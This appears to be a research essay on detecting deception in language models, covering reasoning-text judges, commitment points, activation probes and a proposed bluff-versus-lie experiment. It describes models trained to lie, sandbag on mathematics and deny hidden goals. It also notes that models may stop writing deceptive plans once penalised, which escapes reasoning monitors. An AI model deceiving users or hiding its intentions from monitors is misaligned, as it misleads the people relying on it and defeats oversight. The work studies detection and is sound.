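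### What the reasoning text can show

*Poker Arena* (2026), which profiles language models as poker players, counts a bet on a sufficiently weak hand as an attempted bluff. The bets alone can't show whether the model meant to bluff or misjudged its hand, so a judge looks for signs of intent in the model's reasoning.

The same approach works for the rice seller. Suppose it writes in its reasoning, "my minimum is $1.00, but they'll pay more if they believe it's $1.50", and then tells the buyer it can't go below $1.50. This mismatch nearly rules out a misread instruction and makes a fixed habit unlikely. Role-play is still possible, since a model playing a shrewd character may also write that character's thoughts.

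Finding no plan to mislead in a model's reasoning text is much weaker evidence of honesty than finding one is of deception. A model can work something out without writing it down, and it doesn't always act on what it writes. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, tried to accept deals it had just decided to refuse. Training can also make the text less informative, because a model penalised for writing down a plan to mislead may just stop writing it down. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) say in *Telling FIBS* that developers have repeatedly put pressure on models' reasoning text by accident during training.

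In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested how well a judge model can detect lies by reading another model's reasoning. At the UK AI Security Institute, they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a secret and deny it when asked. Some believed the user was a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. GPT-5.5 Pro then read each model's reasoning and answers and judged whether it was lying. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared.

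That figure favours a judge that reads reasoning, because the researchers had discarded examples in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the secret. It therefore doesn't show how often ordinary models write down their lies. The researchers also checked whether the secret affected other tasks, such as translating a sentence into French when the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The newer Qwen model used the gender it had been taught in 78% of such cases, and the older one in 60%. So, at least much of the time, the models were doing more than reciting the belief they stated. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* treats labels based on reasoning text as sound for current models, but expresses doubt that they will be enough for future ones.

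### Finding where a model commits to deceiving

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for the sentence in the reasoning text at which deception became likely, whereas a judge usually reads the whole text and gives one verdict. They built five environments in which one party knows something the other doesn't and can gain by misleading the other party. A program labels each outcome from the true state of the game, without human judgment.

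| Environment | What counts as deceptive | Deceptive traces with a sharp commitment point |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Misstating the rank of cards played face down | 26.1% to 44.4% |
| Maze guide | Recommending a move that is not on a shortest path | 17.2% to 81.8% |
| Investment advice | Recommending the worst product, which pays the highest commission | 2.2% to 64.5% |
| Used-car sale | Concealing or playing down a known defect | 14.5% to 78.3% |
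| Job offer | Falsely claiming a better offer from another employer | 2.0% to 57.9% |

The ranges cover four small reasoning models: three distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For each situation, the researchers sampled responses until they had one honest and one deceptive. They then cut the reasoning off after sentence *k*, had the model continue from there *M* = 50 times, and calculated the share of continuations that ended deceptively:

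$$\hat{p}(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{continuation } j \text{ is deceptive}\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a deceptive ending and 0 for an honest one. Suppose a job candidate's reasoning leads to a false claim in 15 of 50 continuations before a certain sentence and in 35 of 50 after it, so the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Merrill and Srivastava call a sentence a commitment point if it raises the estimate by more than 0.3, about three times the largest standard error they would expect from sampling. To reduce computation, they searched for large changes instead of testing every sentence, but still sampled about 1.46 million sentences.

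Across the five environments, the share of deceptive traces with a commitment point ranged from 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On average, the first such point came between 57% and 67% of the way through the reasoning. When people read an excerpt that stopped just before the commitment sentence, the majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases. When the excerpt included that sentence, the figure rose to 78.7%.

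For three of the four models, though, most deceptive traces had no commitment point. When the lie was a false claim of a rival job offer, three models had one in fewer than 8% of traces. Perhaps these models were already likely to lie when they began reasoning, which would leave little room for a jump. In the same environment, between 31.5% and 81.6% of honest traces contained a sharp turn towards honesty, which fits this explanation. A reader may therefore find no moment in a deceptive trace when the agent decides to lie.

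Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that the maze environment may count mistakes as deception, because it labels every move off the shortest path deceptive. The guide's instructions list the correct directions, so ignorance is an unlikely cause of wrong directions, but the guide could still slip. The instructions also tell the guide to earn more by keeping the explorer in the maze. In the job environment, the candidate picks from a menu that includes rejecting the offer and claiming a higher one. The researchers say they never prompted deception, and no instruction tells the models to lie, but these two prompts come close to suggesting it.

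### Signals that carry over between environments

Merrill and Srivastava next trained a classifier on four environments and tested whether it could predict commitment points in the fifth. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

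Classifiers that used only the words of the reasoning did little better than guessing, with a best score of 0.544. Classifiers using the models' raw activations scored 0.645 to 0.714, and those using measures of attention, which track how much the model draws on each earlier word, scored 0.641 to 0.729. The best combination reached 0.755. So something about committing to deception other than vocabulary carries over from a card game to a car sale. But even the best classifier ranks about a quarter of pairs in the wrong order.

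The researchers also intervened on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. At a commitment point in the card game, they paired a deceptive sentence with an honest continuation of the same reasoning. They copied the activity of selected heads from the honest text into the model as it processed the deceptive sentence, and measured how much less probable that sentence became. For each model, they chose the smallest set of heads that at least halved the deceptive sentences' probability per word on validation examples from the game.

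These sets contained 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of the total. They reduced the probability by 45.5% to 75.4% on new card games and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other four environments. Randomly chosen heads usually reduced it by less than 15%, but by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B.

Even if a deceptive sentence becomes less probable, the model could still deceive using different words. The researchers therefore ran a small test on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, nudging the selected heads in the honest direction for the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) and then letting the model finish. Deceptive endings fell from 63.0% to 51.9%.

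It is also unclear whether these heads represent something about honesty or just the option the model is about to choose. None of the controls applied the same treatment to a choice between two honest options, such as which of two true selling points to mention. If it changed that choice just as easily, calling the heads a deception circuit would be a mistake.

### How a probe learns to recognise a lie

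A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as dishonesty, from a model's activations. A linear probe takes the activations at one layer, a long list of numbers *h*, and learns a weight for each:

$$P(\text{dishonest}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used way to train a probe, introduced by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025. Researchers give the model the same words, such as "The blue whale is the...", once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe reads the activations before the sentence becomes true or false. Because the words are identical, the probe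 has to rely on whatever the instruction changed inside the model.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

Other kinds of lies are harder to detect. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models across seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of instructions perform near chance on most of these datasets. In the hardest one, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. The benchmark's probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset,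 so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe at a deeper layer usually ranked the lies above honest answers, but it flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several kinds of probe on a separate collection of lies and tested them on four of the benchmark's datasets. The probes' average AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.48. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset averaged 0.93, so the activations contained the necessary information, but its form differed between datasets. Fabrications, omissions and exaggerations were each the best training data in some tests.

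A probe's success on new topics can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly identified lies about science and history, but warns that the probe may have learned the template all the lies shared.

### The same words, true and false

Al Zami and colleagues tested whether a detector was reacting to the words of a denial by comparing lies and honest answers with the same wording. On the hazardous questions, the Llama model answered "I do not know the answer" 78 times when lying and 112 times when being honest. A detector that reacts to the wording can't distinguish the lies from the honest answers.

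To build a detector that could tell lies from identical honest denials, the researchers gave the model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, and wrote the same denial after each. They used the average difference between the two sets of activations to measure whether the model knew the answer. This measure separated lies from honest denials clearly in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught even half of the lies on any model.

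Lies that come from training can also be harder for probes to detect. In the tests by Cooney and colleagues, two kinds of probe had median balanced accuracies of 0.85 and 0.81 on models told to lie, but 0.52 and 0.65 on models trained to keep secrets.

Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better on seven of the same models. They trained larger probes, which read many layers and words at once, on 163,016 varied transcripts. They also trained an eighth model, which promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers and denied doing so. On five of the eight models, their probe distinguished false denials of a hidden goal from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with a secret about gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at mathematics.

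In one comparison, two models each denied having a particular goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. Their visible answers were the same, so no reader could have used them to tell which denials were lies. The probe used no reasoning text, and it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

The researchers kept only lies that a monitor had recognised from the reasoning, so the test doesn't show how well probes detect lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal. Researchers can also ask the model whether it was truthful and compare the probabilities of an admission and a denial. This simpler method did about as well as the probe on the eight models, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908.

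Their cloud-company model also shows that a role can affect the probe's results. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, but with free users, for whom the model behaved normally, it flagged only 2% of the denials that it had this goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may "believe" it has no such goal. Similarly, an agent absorbed in the role of a shrewd seller might not register that its stated minimum is false, and a probe would then miss it.

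### Whether a probe can tell a bluff from a lie

Detecting falsehood is only part of the problem in bargaining. None of the studies cited here tested whether a probe can distinguish a conventional bluff from a false statement that the counterpart is entitled to rely on.

The way researchers label their examples makes such a result unlikely. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes to find statements that the model believes to be false, and deliberately excluded deceptive intent and misleading truths. Under this scheme, "I can't go below $1.50" and "this rice has never been damp" get the same label if the seller knows that both are false. "I turned down $1.40 this morning" counts as honest if it is true, even if it is misleading. A probe that learned these labels perfectly would flag both the bluff about the price and the fraud about the rice, but would miss the misleading truth.

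Natarajan and colleagues trained separate probes for 16 kinds of deception, including one called "bluff". Its scores rose and fell with those of the probes for overt lies and concealment. But "bluff" here meant stating an answer confidently while unsure of it, not misstating a limit in a negotiation. The study also included controls for harmless behaviour, such as joking and role-play, which formed a separate group. That gives some hope that models represent accepted falsehoods differently from deceit. However, the standard probe often flagged harmless fiction as deceptive.

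The attention-head experiment points the other way. Merrill and Srivastava chose the attention heads using a card game where everyone expects bluffing, and the same heads affected the concealment of car defects and false claims about job offers. This suggests that the heads carry something common to accepted bluffs and serious deception. The evidence is indirect because the researchers weren't comparing the two, and the heads may not be specific to deception.

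No probe of the seller's agent could show whether a buyer is entitled to rely on a claim, because that depends on the law, the market and what the buyer knows, all of which lie outside the agent. At most, a probe could show what convention the agent believes applies, or whether the agent expects the buyer to believe the claim.

### A decisive experiment

A good test would keep the seller's sentence the same and vary both whether it is true and which convention applies. Suppose an AI seller says "I can't go below $1.50" in two markets. In one, a bazaar, everyone knows that stated limits are opening positions. In the other, a declared-price market, the rules require sellers to state their true limits, and buyers rely on those statements.

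| Market | Real minimum is $1.50 | Real minimum is $1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Bazaar | True statement | Conventional bluff |
| Declared-price market | True statement | Lie the buyer may rely on |

Comparing only the bluff with the lie would not be enough, because a probe could separate them just by detecting which market's rules were in the prompt. The true statements correct for this. If *s* is the probe's average score in each cell, the quantity to measure is

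$$D = (s_{\text{lie}} - s_{\text{true, declared}}) - (s_{\text{bluff}} - s_{\text{true, bazaar}}).$$

*D* is zero if the probe detects only falsehood, because the bluff and the lie then score higher than a true statement by the same amount. It is also zero if the probe detects only the market, because both scores in one row then rise equally. *D* is positive only if a falsehood raises the probe's score more when buyers rely on the claim.

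The researchers would need to train the probe on some wordings of the rules and test it on others, so that it could not succeed by memorising a phrase. During training, they could write the seller's sentence for the agent, as Al Zami and colleagues did with their denials, but the test should use messages the agent chose itself. Before each negotiation, they would ask the agent to state its minimum and the market's rule, because an apparent bluff in the declared-price market might otherwise be a misunderstanding. They would also need to measure what buyers believed, to confirm that bazaar buyers discounted the claim.

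To separate the convention from the agent's expectations, a third market would allow bluffing, but the agent would know that the buyer had never heard of this rule. A probe should classify the false minimum as a bluff if it tracks the rules, and as a lie if it tracks what the agent expects the buyer to believe.

The experiment should separately vary whether the seller itself is allowed to bluff, much as *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* varied permission to lie. Otherwise, the probe might be detecting disobedience to the principal rather than deception of the buyer. Testing the probe on false claims about the goods and on invented rival buyers would show whether the result extends beyond minimum prices, and testing it on true but misleading remarks would show whether it extends beyond falsehoods.

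The researchers could strengthen the evidence by shifting the agent's activations in the direction the probe found, then letting the agent continue from several points in its reasoning. If that direction concerns reliance, the shift should reduce lies in the declared-price market, leave bluffs in the bazaar mostly unchanged, and have no effect on choices between two honest messages.

If *D* were zero for every probe, developers could still combine a probe with an ordinary reading of the transcript. The probe would estimate whether the agent believed its claim, and the transcript would show whether the claim concerned the agent's own limit, a rival offer or the goods. Developers could then apply something like the American lawyers' rule, but they would not know whether a seller who misstated its minimum expected the buyer to discount the figure or hoped to be believed.
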